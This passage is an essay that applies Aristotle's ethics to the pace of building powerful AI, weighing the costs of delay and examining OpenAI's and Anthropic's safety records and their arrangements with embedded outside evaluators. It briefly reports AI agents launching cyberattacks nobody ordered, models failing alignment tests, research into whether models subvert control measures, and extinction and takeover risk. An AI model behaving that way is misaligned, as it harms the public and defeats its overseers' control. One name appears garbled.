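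The cut in the risk of extinction that would justify a year's delay halves as well, from Carlsmith's 0.75 percentage points to

30 million / 8 billion = 0.375 percentage points

If superintelligence would prevent only a tenth of deaths, 6 million people would die because of the delay, and the delay would have to lower the risk by only 0.075 percentage points to offset those deaths.

Thirty million deaths would be dreadful, and anyone who proposes a delay should admit it. But the decision depends on how much safer the extra year would make AI. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, which would easily outweigh the deaths from delay. Someone who thinks safety research is making no progress, or that a delay would only let less careful developers catch up, could reasonably disagree. Andreessen leaves out this side of the calculation when he calls delay a form of murder.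 A company that launched with a 10 per cent risk of killing everyone would cause an expected 800 million deaths, so by his reasoning that launch would also be a form of murder.

### Fast first, then slow

Bostrom advises developers to move quickly towards AGI and then be ready to slow down before they deploy it fully, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Researchers would learn most in the first weeks and months after AGI existed, because they could test the actual system and use its abilities in their own work. After that, progress would slow. In many versions of his model, the best pause before full deployment lasts between a few months and a few years.

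He is also wary of pausing badly. A pause that comes too early may convince people that pausing is pointless. A ban with an exemption for national security could move the work into secret military projects, and a temporary ban could become permanent. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to use up its lead on extra precautions, because that kind of pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he thinks any such lead is currently only a few months.

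This brings Bostrom closer to Amodei than his comparison to surgery suggests. Both think extra time is more useful when researchers have dangerous systems to study. If today's models are near enough to AGI, someone who accepts Bostrom's advice could already support a slowdown.

### Is it kinder to hurry?

The charge that cautious people are indifferent to the sick is most serious when we consider whom a delay would harm. Bostrom points out that people who are old, ill, poor or miserable have less to lose from taking a risk and less time to wait for the risk to fall. If policy should give extra weight to the worst off, that is a reason to go faster. A man with motor neurone disease won't live to see the results of ten more years of testing, though a healthy, well-paid researcher who wants that delay probably will.

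Anyone who favours delay should have an answer for that man. The best one is that he may also care what happens to his children, and that a catastrophe would kill sick people along with everyone else. Bostrom recognises the first point but replies that young people also love their parents and grandparents, so the two concerns may roughly cancel out.

Wanting to hurry isn't proof of benevolence, either. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even riskier gambles than would be rational for humanity as a whole. An ageing billionaire who cared only about himself might be keener on speed than someone who cared about everyone. A person can also feel the urgency strongly and still want to slow down. Amodei, who survived an early-stage cancer that doctors couldn't have treated fifty years ago, is one example.

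### Does it take courage?

In Book III of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that a brave person faces danger for a noble end and fears the right things to the right degree. An AI company may be trying to cure the sick, which is a noble end, while also trying to get rich and beat a rival, which are not.

Aristotle also describes people who only look brave, including those who have won so often that they expect no harm. Andreessen resembles them. He lists past victories, such as vaccines against pandemics and the Green Revolution against famine, and concludes that more technology can solve any material problem. He includes "existential risk" among the names of a campaign to demoralise society, and calls his opponents' fears unwarranted. He may be right, but he doesn't need courage to go ahead if he sees nothing to fear.

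Some people who know the field well think AI is very dangerous. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone at about 50 per cent. This is his own judgement, and nobody knows the true figure. But his estimate makes wolajacy and Bostrom better candidates for courage than Andreessen, because they admit that the danger could be large and still argue for going ahead.

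The appeal to courage is difficult to sustain because Aristotle's main example is a soldier who risks his own life in battle, whereas developers who launch a superintelligence also risk the lives of 8 billion other people. We wouldn't call a driver brave for overtaking on a blind bend with someone else's children in the car. Häggström complains that Bostrom writes "not a word about consent". He thinks builders should have the consent of at least a solid majority, though not of every person on Earth, since requiring that would amount to a ban.

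The best reply is that delay also puts people at risk without their consent. The man with motor neurone disease never agreed to wait. If neither building nor waiting has everyone's consent, the lack of consent can't rule out one and not the other. People also call leaders brave for decisions that endanger others. A prime minister who refuses to surrender to an invader may show great courage, even though most of those who die will be soldiers and civilians.

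This reply shows that courage doesn't require everybody's permission, but it doesn't help a private company much. The public gave the prime minister her office and can take it away, while the heads of AI companies chose this task for themselves. Bostrom's comparison with surgery has the same problem. A surgeon may operate without asking if the patient is unconscious and will otherwise die, but has to ask a patient who is awake, and she may refuse even an operation that would probably lengthen her life. The public can be asked, like the patient who is awake. If voters understood the danger and chose to go fast for the sake of the sick, that could be a courageous choice, though it would still endanger people who voted against it. Without such a choice, the founder of an AI company can show courage by risking his own money and career, but not by risking everyone else's life.

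## Does the doctrine of the mean favour any of these policies?

Aristotle's account of the mean, in Book II of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, places each virtue between two vices. It doesn't follow that virtue ethics favours pacing, which Amodei calls a middle way, over a halt that looks like too little or a race that looks like too much. One passage in Aristotle's account could count against pacing altogether.

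### The trainer and the wrestler

Aristotle observes that people can take more or less of anything divisible, and he distinguishes two senses of "intermediate". The intermediate in the thing itself is the point equally far from both ends, and it is the same for everyone. If ten is many and two is few, the intermediate is six, which is four away from each. The intermediate relative to us is the amount that is neither too much nor too little, which varies from person to person.

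Aristotle's example is a trainer deciding how much an athlete should eat. If ten pounds of food is too much for someone and two pounds is too little, it doesn't follow that the trainer will order six. Six pounds might be too little for Milo, a famous wrestler, and too much for a beginner. The trainer has to know the athlete to work out the right amount.

Rosalind Hursthouse develops the example in *The Central Doctrine of the Mean*, her chapter in Kraut's guide to the *Ethics*. Even Milo's ration would change over time. The trainer might order eight pounds while Milo is building himself up, four once he has put on weight, and a different diet after an illness. The trainer would also care about the kind of food, since people can ruin their health by eating the right quantity of the wrong things. The changing ration fits Amodei's view that the right pace for AI has changed since 2023, and a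 serious incident could change it again.

Hursthouse takes the "us" in "relative to us" to mean human beings, and the aim to be the human good, not whatever each of us wants. She imagines a woman who wants her husband to go away for a week so that she can see her lover. The woman may judge perfectly how to seem neither too eager for him to leave nor too indifferent. If the mean depended only on her aim, she would have hit it. An AI company that mainly wants to beat its rivals can likewise be clever enough to find the speed that suits its purpose, fast enough to stay ahead and careful enough to avoid a scandal, but that speed isn't a mean in Aristotle's sense.

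Aristotle applies the mean to feelings as well as actions. People can feel fear, confidence, anger or pity too much or too little. The mean, which is also best, is to feel them at the right times, about the right things, towards the right people, for the right reason and in the right way. He defines virtue as a settled disposition to choose the mean relative to us, which is determined by the judgement of a person of practical wisdom rather than by the position of the extremes.

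Aristotle adds that virtue is a mean by definition but an extreme "with regard to what is best and right", so the mean need not be moderate. The campaign against smallpox aimed for zero cases worldwide. A campaign to halve the number of cases would have been more moderate but worse. In *Aristotle's Doctrine of the Mean*, Losin (1987) rejects the popular reading of the doctrine as a call for moderation because Aristotle thought people should do some things with their whole being and other things never.

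### Anyone can claim the middle

Suppose policies are scored by pace from 0, a complete halt, to 10, an all-out race. If proposals range from 0 to 6, the midpoint is 3. If somebody then proposes 10, the midpoint rises to 5, although the models are just as dangerous and safety research has not advanced. Someone who always chose the midpoint would now develop AI two-thirds faster because of one new proposal. People would soon learn to exploit this rule by arguing for a 10 when they wanted a 5.

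The midpoint also depends on the units. Suppose that models' abilities double every three months under one policy and every twelve months under another. If we measure the months per doubling, the midpoint is a doubling every 7.5 months. If we measure doublings per year, the policies are at 4 and 1, so the midpoint is 2.5 a year, or one every 4.8 months. The second midpoint is more than 50% faster than the first.

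Aristotle noticed that people at the extremes "lay claim to the middle place", especially when the mean has no name of its own. This claim is easy to make about AI because nearly every policy lies between two others. ARC's *AI* describes a divide between people who see technology as doom and people who see it as salvation, and turns to the philosophical tradition instead. A writer in Asia Times finds a "third possibility" between Western calls to ban superintelligence and a Chinese view of AI as a tool for technological progress. Even a supporter of the ban can claim to stand between racing and giving up AI altogether. These proposals differ a great deal, so being in the middle can't be enough to make a policy right.

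Criticism from both sides is also weak evidence that a policy lies at the mean. Aristotle observes that a coward calls the brave man rash, while a rash man calls him a coward. Amodei says that Anthropic's warnings have brought accusations of "doomerism", and critics on the other side call his company reckless for building at all. But anyone who isn't at one end of the scale can expect criticism from both sides. A person at 8, for example, will seem timid to someone at 10 and reckless to someone at 2.

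The philosopher Michael Pakaluk argues in *Where I stand (at least) on the Doctrine of the Mean* (2006) that neither the extremes nor a rule to "find the intermediate" specifies the mean, which depends on something that must be settled first. To call racing an excess, Amodei needs evidence that it is too fast, such as companies training new models before they understand why the old ones misbehaved. That evidence would support slowing down even if nobody had proposed a halt.

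### Fearing the wrong things

Philosophers disagree about whether mistakes are always a matter of too much or too little. The modern dispute began with J. O. Urmson's defence of the doctrine in *Aristotle's Doctrine of the Mean* (Urmson 1980, first published in 1973). He held that each virtue of character has its own feeling, which people can be disposed to show too much, too little or to the right degree. He thought this claim was substantial and broadly true.

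Hursthouse replied in "A False Doctrine of the Mean" with the example of a "fearless phobic", who is terrified of the dark, enclosed spaces and mice but has no fear of death, pain or injury. A brave person might also fear three things, perhaps just as strongly, but the phobic fears the wrong three. Martin (1994), in *An Ingenuous Account of the Doctrine of the Mean*, quotes her conclusion that the objects of such feelings are not too many or too few "but just plain wrong". Hursthouse also thought it would be very mysterious if every virtue had exactly two opposite vices.

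In her later chapter, Hursthouse says she thinks Aristotle went astray by relying on the mean as a general principle of Greek science. He also used it in his biology, where it led him to say that the heart has three chambers, with a middle one of intermediate size. She calls the principle "simply whacky", but she keeps his list of the respects in which people can go wrong and his comparison of virtue to finding the centre of a circle, which people can miss in any direction.

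Her example has a counterpart in AI. Suppose two companies both develop at 5 on the scale. One fears that it will lose control of its models, that criminals will misuse them, and that its tests have missed something. The other fears a rival's launch, a fall in its share price and embarrassing headlines. They may worry equally and spend the same amount on reducing risk. The second company is still badly run because it fears the wrong things, and moving from 5 to 4 wouldn't correct that.

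Defenders of Aristotle have several replies. Pakaluk thinks it is meaningless to count the objects of fear, because someone who fears mice could be said to fear one thing or, if there are 38 species of mouse, 38 things. Hursthouse would have to show that there is no better way of understanding excess. Martin argues that she attacks a claim Aristotle never made, because the doctrine says that each virtue needs *at least* two opposite vices, one of excess and one of deficiency, and allows many others. More recently, Colgrove (2024), in *Defending the Doctrine of the Mean Against Counterexamples*, defends it for honesty, fair-mindedness and patience, which critics say don't fit it.

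Martin's reply is the most useful for policy because it accounts for direction. The Greek words for excess and deficiency also mean overshooting and undershooting. An archer has to aim in the right direction before it matters whether the arrow falls short. Speed is like the distance of the shot, and a company's choice of what to build, and why, is like its direction. Ober and Tasioulas think that artificial general intelligence is the wrong target, so they wouldn't be satisfied if companies approached it slowly, and a scale from 0 to 10 can't represent their view.

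Martin also concludes that simple excess and deficiency are the least bad vices. A man whose sexual appetite is too strong but directed at his wife is much nearer to virtue than an adulterer whose appetite is ordinary. Similarly, a company that hurries a little too much to cure a disease is nearer to virtue than one that works patiently on a system for seizing power.

A different reply draws on *Aristotle's Contrary Psychology* (Groarke 2015), which argues that Aristotle saw virtue as a balance between two opposed inclinations, neither of which is merely the absence of the other. This fits courage, which concerns both fear and confidence. Losin points out that the two can vary independently, so a person can have too much of both. A founder who is terrified of AI but certain that his own team can control it may be an example. His fear slows him down and his confidence speeds him up, so he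 might end up at 5 and look moderate even though both his fear and his confidence are mistaken.

These replies make the doctrine more plausible as an account of virtue than Hursthouse allows, but none of them turns it into a method for choosing how fast to develop powerful AI.

### Acts that have no right amount

Some acts and feelings have no mean. Aristotle lists spite, shamelessness and envy among the feelings, and adultery, theft and murder among the acts. Their names already imply that they are bad. Choosing the right woman, time and way does not make adultery right.

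Aristotle lists some actions, such as adultery, that are wrong no matter when or how they are done. If gambling with our lives, as Coxon accused AI companies of doing, belongs on that list, then a company that did it slowly would still be acting wrongly. Pacing could not be defended as a mean, and the right policy would be to stop, however extreme that sounded.

Whether gambling with lives belongs on Aristotle's list of actions that have no mean depends partly on how to read the passage. W. F. R. Hardie, whose interpretation Martin discusses, thought a word like "murder" names only the excessive or deficient part of a wider range of action. On this reading, "gambling with lives" would mean taking too much risk with them, and a company could stop gambling by reducing the risk. Martin disagrees. He thinks "cowardly" and "unjust" work that way, but that adultery, theft and murder are bad in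 themselves and not because they are too much of something. If gambling with lives is wrong in the way theft is, doing less of it is still wrong. In a thesis on these acts, Saenz Zavala asks what makes them wrong if excess and deficiency don't.

In favour of Hardie's reading, imposing a risk of death on other people can be acceptable in small amounts, unlike murder. Everyone imposes some such risk, for instance by driving to work. If a new model had a one in a trillion chance of killing all 8 billion people, the expected number of deaths would be 0.008, and few people would call its release a gamble with humanity. If the chance were 10 per cent, Hubinger's figure, almost everyone would.

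One reply is that gambling with lives may be wrong for the same reason as theft. A thief wrongs the owner however little he takes, because he takes it without permission, and the gambler stakes something that belongs to other people. Drivers have a kind of permission, since they follow traffic laws that the public can change, and the people they endanger also benefit from the roads. AI companies lack even that kind of permission to risk everyone's lives. So it is reasonable to say that no speed is right for a company that believes it is running such a risk and has no public authority to do so.

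This conclusion is narrower than a ban on building powerful AI. Amodei can answer that he wants a slower pace because it would reduce the danger, and laws because they would give the public a say. If pacing achieved both, companies would no longer be gambling in the relevant sense. But then the justification for pacing would be the lower risk and the public's agreement. There would be no reason to choose a moderate speed that left the danger as high as before and gave the public no say.

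People who want to go faster can argue the same way, as Andreessen does when he calls delay a form of murder. But if delay were murder, it would have no right amount either, and a company that spent one afternoon on testing would be guilty of murder, which nobody believes. Anyone who calls an act by a name from Aristotle's list has to show that the act deserves the name.

### The worse extreme

The mean is hard to hit, so Aristotle gives some practical advice. People should first steer away from whichever extreme is more opposed to the mean, since one extreme is usually a worse mistake than the other. They should also notice which errors they are prone to and pull the other way, as people straighten a bent stick by bending it back past straight. Above all, they should beware of pleasure, because nobody judges it impartially.

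Aristotle illustrates the first piece of advice with a line from the *Odyssey* about holding a ship away from the surf and spray. The ship has to pass between Charybdis, a whirlpool that could swallow it whole, and Scylla, a monster that will snatch six of the crew. Odysseus steers towards Scylla, because it is better to lose six men than everyone.

The case for caution about AI is similar. Governments can speed up development that is too slow, but they may be unable to undo a loss of control. That is a reason to aim for the slow side of the mean when it is unclear where the mean lies. But delay could lead to far more than six deaths, and at some point the danger it averts would be too small to justify them.

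The advice about our own tendencies also favours a slower pace for the companies. Karpf writes that the path of any emerging technology "bends toward money", and notes that in September Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and claiming a potential market of $30 trillion. Its leaders may be sincere about safety, but speed would also make them rich, and nobody judges the prospect of wealth impartially. Losin compares a person who corrects for a bias to an archer who aims into the wind. If a developer honestly judges that the right pace is 6, and such judgements have usually been about 2 too high, it should aim for 4.

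People are biased in different directions, though. Losin says that a naturally timid person may have to aim at what looks rash. Officials may be in that position, because the public will blame them for a disaster they allowed but may never hear about a cure they delayed. Two people can also correct for the same bias. If a developer who favours 6 has already come down to 4, and a regulator assumes that every developer's proposal is 2 too high, the regulator will settle on 2. The developer should therefore say how much she has already allowed for her bias.

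Supporters of developing AI quickly can also find an argument in the same chapters. Aristotle says that cowardice is more opposed to courage than rashness is, because rashness is more like courage. If building AI is a test of courage, and people are unsure how much boldness is right, it seems they should err on the side of boldness.

The argument assumes that courage is the relevant virtue, but the decision also involves desires for wealth, fame and the pleasure of solving a hard problem, which belong more naturally with temperance, broadly understood. Aristotle thinks the worse extreme for temperance is the excess, self-indulgence, whereas for courage it is the deficiency, cowardice. The advice to avoid the worse extreme can therefore favour speed or restraint, depending on which virtue someone picks.

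The other weakness comes from Aristotle's reasons. He says one extreme seems more opposed to the mean partly because it is less like the mean and partly because people naturally tend towards it. In battle, most soldiers are more tempted to run away than to charge alone, so leaning towards boldness is sensible advice for them. People who start companies to build superintelligence are unlikely to lack boldness. A founder who used Aristotle's remark to excuse going faster would be moving further towards the extreme he already tends towards.

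Aristotle's advice favours more caution from the companies now making most of the decisions, but it would favour boldness in a country whose regulators had become timid.

### Using the doctrine on a real decision

The doctrine is most useful as a list of ways to go wrong. Hursthouse counts six to eight of them, depending on the virtue. Suppose a company announces that it will pause for six months before it trains its next model. On the 0–10 scale this is simply a move towards 0. Aristotle's list leads to more searching questions:

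- Is this the right time, or has the company waited until a better-tested rival was about to overtake it?
- Is the pause about the right things? Cyberattacks that nobody ordered are a reason to stop. Rude answers that embarrassed the company probably aren't.
- Has the company considered the right people, including patients who will wait longer for treatment and members of the public who bear the risk?
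- Is the reason safety, or is a new data centre late and "pause" sounds better than "delay"?
- Is the company going about it in the right way, by letting outsiders check that training has stopped, or is it continuing the work under another name?
- Will the pause last until the company has found and repaired the fault, or only until the newspapers lose interest?

A pause could be the right length and still fail most of these tests. Hursthouse thinks the list is one of Aristotle's most practically instructive ideas, because people like to congratulate themselves as soon as they have got one thing right, and going through the whole list makes this difficult. The same tests apply to a company's decision to launch.

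Other philosophers have been much less impressed. Losin quotes Bernard Williams, who called the doctrine one of the least useful parts of Aristotle's system and "better forgotten". Koehn (2012) reports in *The Archer and Aristotle's Doctrine of the Mean* that Jonathan Barnes judged it a practical and theoretical failure. Koehn defends the doctrine by explaining the mean as what is sufficient for an objective. That is a sensible way to think about a pause, which should last long enough to achieve its purpose, but someone still has to decide what that purpose is and how long achieving it will take.

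Williams and Barnes have a strong case if the doctrine is supposed to give a verdict. Losin admits that it doesn't give detailed guidance, but argues that Aristotle never meant it to. He says a practically wise person can advise others but can't find the mean for them. Aristotle writes that "the decision rests with perception", meaning close attention to the particular case. He also says that nobody blames a person who misses the mean by a little, so two good developers could reasonably choose pauses of five months and seven. A disagreement over whether the chance of catastrophe was 1 per cent or 50 would be harder for them to accept, because it would affect nearly every answer on the list. They would have to settle it by studying the models.

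## Does the good character of developers justify letting them build?

Someone can believe most of what critics say about the danger of AI and still work at an AI company. They may reason that powerful AI is coming whatever any one company does, so careful people should build it before careless people do. OpenAI's founders reasoned this way in 2015, when they were worried about Google. Some of their staff later came to worry about OpenAI and left to found Anthropic, which describes its position as a calculated bet. The argument relies heavily on character, because the bet succeeds only if these builders really are more careful than their rivals and stay that way.

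### What a careful firm adds to the race

Suppose a catastrophe is 20 per cent likely if a careless firm builds superintelligence first, and 10 per cent likely if a careful firm does. With only careless firms in the race, the risk is 20 per cent. If a careful firm enters and has a 40 per cent chance of winning, the risk becomes

0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 20% = 16%

If the catastrophe would kill everyone, reducing its probability by four percentage points would save an expected 320 million lives, which is a very good reason to enter.

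But a new competitor also leaves everyone with less time for testing. Suppose its entry speeds up the race enough to raise every risk by a quarter, to 12.5 per cent for the careful firm and 25 per cent for the careless one:

0.4 × 12.5% + 0.6 × 25% = 20%

The careful firm has then achieved nothing. If a firm has a smaller chance of winning, a smaller increase in the risks is enough for its entry to do harm. If its chance is 20 per cent, its entry makes things worse once it raises the risks by more than about 11 per cent.

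The result also depends on whether the careful firm stays careful. If competition raises its risk from 10 per cent to 15, its entry lowers the total only to 18 per cent, before accounting for the faster race. But Amodei thinks Anthropic's good practices spread to its competitors. If this cuts the careless firm's risk from 20 per cent to 17, the total is 14.2 per cent, or 17.75 per cent with the faster race, and entering is worthwhile after all.

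Before he founded Anthropic, Dario Amodei helped lead the OpenAI team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3. According to the journalist Karen Hao's history of OpenAI, some colleagues wanted to enlarge the models gradually, while he wanted to use all ten thousand chips of a new supercomputer on one model. He thought a lead would give OpenAI time to make the model safe before releasing it. Instead, GPT-3 helped persuade researchers at Google and Meta to ask for similar resources. Hao doubts that any other company would have spent so much on language models before ChatGPT. If she is right, powerful AI was not coming anyway in 2019, or at least not so soon, and people who believed it was coming helped bring it about. The claim that it is coming anyway is much safer in 2026, when several leading companies have similar capabilities.

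Anthropic can point to its decision in 2022 to hold back a chatbot that was working before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It did so partly to avoid setting off a race, but the race started a few months later without Anthropic's chatbot.

The argument also becomes weaker as more firms act on it. Suppose a second careful firm enters, the two careful firms together have a 60 per cent chance of winning, and each entry speeds up the race enough to raise every risk by a quarter. Without this speed-up, the second entry would lower the risk from 16 per cent to 14. With it, the risk is 14% × 1.25 × 1.25, or about 22 per cent, which is higher than if neither had entered. Founders who ignore how their own entry speeds up the race will each think they are reducing the risk.

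Even if the calculation favours entering, a firm has only limited permission to build. If a bus driver is drunk and won't stop, and nobody can stop the bus, a sober passenger is right to take the wheel. But she shouldn't then drive wherever she likes, and she should pull over as soon as she can. Similarly, a firm that builds only because others would has reason to support a workable law that stops or slows all of them. Amodei's call for legislation that would bind Anthropic is what one would expect from someone who sincerely accepts this argument.

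### Seminary students in a hurry

In 1973 the psychologists John Darley and Daniel Batson published an experiment that bears on whether carefulness would last. They asked 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary to prepare a short talk in one building and walk to another to record it. Some were to speak about jobs for seminary graduates, and others about the parable of the Good Samaritan, who stops to help an injured traveller after two religious men have passed him by. The researchers told some of the students that they were already late, others that an assistant was ready for them, and the rest that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man working for the researchers, who was slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning.

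In Darley and Batson's experiment, 63 per cent of the students with time to spare offered some help, compared with 45 per cent of those who were due at once and 10 per cent of those who were late. The students' religious outlook didn't predict who would stop. Among those about to speak on the Good Samaritan, 53 per cent helped, compared with 29 per cent of the others. Darley and Batson concluded that the topic had no effect because this difference wasn't statistically significant, but Anthony Greenwald argued in 1975 that the data gave some support for an effect.

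Gilbert Harman and John Doris used experiments of this kind to argue that few people have the dispositions virtue ethicists describe, and that we are wrong to explain people's actions by their characters. This view is called situationism. If people had a settled disposition to be compassionate, a few minutes either way shouldn't decide whether they helped a man who might be seriously ill, but such small changes in circumstances do seem to decide it. Harman went further and suggested that there may be no such thing as character traits.

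Staff at a company in a race are in much the same position as the late students. They know that a competitor may launch next week, which makes it easy to ignore an odd result in a safety test. Talking about safety every day may protect them no better than preparing to talk about the Good Samaritan protected the students. In 1978 Batson and his colleagues ran another version of the experiment and found that hurry reduced helping mainly among students who believed the researcher badly needed their results. Those students seem to have been torn between two people who needed them. This version is an even closer parallel, because many people at AI companies believe that a great deal depends on their company being first.

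Unlike the students, who had a few seconds to decide, a company has weeks. It can also prepare, for example by giving someone outside the product team the power to stop a launch.

Defenders of virtue ethics reply that one act shows little about anyone's character. This point has some mathematics behind it. In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal. A child's honesty on one test was a poor guide to honesty on another, with an average correlation of about 0.23, where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one. But if researchers add up nine such tests, the expected correlation with another set of nine is

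(9 × 0.23) / (1 + 8 × 0.23) ≈ 0.73

A company's conduct over several years is better evidence of its character than any one launch or resignation, because a long record can reveal a trait that single acts don't show.

Another reply is that Aristotle never thought full virtue was common, so he would have expected most people to fail such an experiment. This reply defends virtue ethics as a theory, but it doesn't support relying on developers' characters, because a regulator would have to assume that the heads of AI companies probably lack full virtue, like nearly everyone else.

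The evidence for situationism is weaker than it looked in 1999. The late group in the Princeton seminary experiment had only ten students, one of whom helped, which is compatible with a true rate of helping anywhere from almost zero to over 40 per cent. In another often-cited experiment, 14 of 16 people who had just found a coin in a telephone booth helped a stranger pick up some papers, compared with 1 of 25 who hadn't found one, but later researchers failed to reproduce the effect. Richard Philpot and his colleagues studied security-camera footage of 219 street conflicts in three countries and found that a bystander intervened in about nine out of ten. David Funder and Daniel Ozer calculated in 1983 that the effect of hurry on the seminary students was equivalent to a correlation of about 0.39, roughly the size that critics of personality research had dismissed as too small to matter.

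Harman's claim that character may not exist therefore looks wrong. But a milder claim still holds, that most people's good dispositions are inconsistent and that people are more affected by pressure than they expect. This weakens the case for the careful firm, which depends on the firm being twice as safe as its competitor while competing in the same race.

### Training better developers

Thilo Hagendorff, an AI ethicist, accepts much of this but still thinks virtue is the best place to start. In *AI virtues*, Hagendorff (2020) took the principles that recur in AI ethics guidelines and asked which traits would lead people to follow them without being told. He arrived at justice, honesty, responsibility and care. An honest developer, for instance, will be open about technical faults whether or not a rule requires it. Hagendorff then added two "second-order virtues", prudence and fortitude,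 to help people overcome the hidden psychological forces that stop them acting on the other four.

Hagendorff supports his claim that principles alone do little with studies in which ethics professors behaved no better than other people and ethical principles had no significant influence on developers' decisions. The finding about ethics professors also counts against some ways of teaching virtue, since the professors had presumably read about it. Hagendorff wants organisations to change along with the people in them, and he admits that economic pressure can override good intentions.

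He argues that if AI practitioners have a reputation for virtue, the public will quickly forgive their inevitable mistakes. He counts this as a benefit, but it ought to worry a regulator. Quick forgiveness might do little harm after a minor fault in a small application. But if a model had broken into systems nobody told it to attack, quick forgiveness would remove one of the few pressures on the company to find out why.

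### OpenAI's record

As well as relying on good character, OpenAI's founders put the company under a non-profit board that owed its duty to humanity, not to investors, and could dismiss the chief executive. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he hadn't been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Five days after the dismissal, OpenAI announced that Altman would return, and most of the directors who had voted against him lost their seats.

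People still disagree about whether Altman had been candid. A law firm hired by OpenAI reported in March 2024 that trust between him and the board had broken down, but that the dismissal didn't arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development, and that his conduct hadn't required his dismissal. Two months later Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said that the board had learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had several times given it inaccurate information about safety processes. The new chair responded by citing the law firm's findings. That same month, the public learned that OpenAI had made departing employees sign agreements never to criticise it, or lose shares they had already earned. Altman apologised and said he hadn't known about the threat to their shares, and the company released former employees from the agreements.

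The board was there in case the chief executive's character wasn't good enough, but it couldn't make Altman's dismissal last a week. None of this proves that he is dishonest. The employees who wanted him back may have sincerely thought the board was wrong. Many were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at around $86 billion, and his dismissal had put that deal in doubt.

Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, who leads the company's safety work, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests. Shelving a finished model costs money and gives competitors an opening, so it is better evidence of good character than a statement of principles. But a purely self-interested company might have done the same two months after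 its agents had carried out cyberattacks, since another incident could have hurt it more than a delay. The delay was also short, as a successor came out in mid-November.

That decision wasn't the only one of its kind. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both OpenAI and Anthropic have reported slowing part of their models' training to improve safety. By the reasoning about the schoolchildren, several such sacrifices should be stronger evidence of character than one.

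### Anthropic's record

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic made its best-known promise, which was to pause training if its models' abilities outran its safety measures. It revised the policy several times, and in February 2026 it dropped the promise to pause even if its competitors did not. It now publishes safety goals and regular risk reports, and has outsiders review some of the reports.

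Critics think that Anthropic dropped the promise when keeping it was about to require a real sacrifice. Anthropic answers that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. This is also the argument for entering the race in the first place, and it may well be correct. But anybody could have made it in 2023, when Anthropic was winning trust by promising the opposite. A person of practical wisdom changes a plan that has stopped making sense and says so openly, as Anthropic did. She would also have been slower to make a promise whose main difficulty was already visible.

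Anthropic's lobbying has prompted a similar argument. In 2024 the company asked California's legislators to remove a proposed agency from an AI safety bill, SB 1047, and to focus on penalties after harm occurred. Critics saw this as defending companies' freedom to take risks with other people's lives. Anthropic objected that the agency's mandate was vague and might hurt smaller developers. After legislators amended the bill, the company wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it, and in 2025 Anthropic endorsed a successor that became law. Anthropic seems to want regulation and also to want to shape it, which is less admirable than disinterested support but much better than opposition.

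Questions about candour have also come up. Anthropic's policy sets an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) writes that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". He writes that in a private version of the same report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered the true figure more likely to be lower than higher, but called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators.

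The difference between 1.97 and 2 hardly matters for safety, but it matters more for honesty. An honest person avoids leaving a false impression even when each sentence is true, and "not yet" sounds more confident than the private version. In Anthropic's favour, it gave METR the private version, without which nobody outside the company could have noticed the difference.

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, has spoken at the Vatican about the pride, ambition and commercial pressure that people who build AI face. He deserves credit for saying this about his own profession, and it makes a charge of plain hypocrisy harder to sustain. But knowing about a temptation doesn't remove it, so anyone who believes Olah has a reason to want outsiders to check what his company does.

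### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic partly agrees, and has started showing unpublished safety information to independent evaluators, who then publish their conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors.

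*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, gives the fullest account of the terms of METR's access to Anthropic. Six people from METR have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment. It withholds customer data, legal advice and the design of its models, on the grounds that METR also works with competitors and the design could leak. The six may not share what they learn with the rest of METR.

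OpenAI followed a month later. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors, each with a defined task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says its team will investigate whether models try to subvert the methods that keep them, or their successors, under control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is frank that its own access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Three of the arrangements compare as follows:

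| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Size** | Six people | Six people for four months | A team for six weeks |
| **Access** | Close to that of the company's own risk team | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A few models and selected alignment tests; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| **What the company can keep out of print** | Information in agreed categories; Anthropic decides what belongs in them | Confidential information, including evidence for conclusions | Non-public information, and all results about models used only inside OpenAI |

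In every case the evaluators may say publicly that the company restricted them. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic wouldn't be able to silence METR. Anthropic can't suppress METR's conclusions, but it has more control over whether METR can publish the evidence for them.

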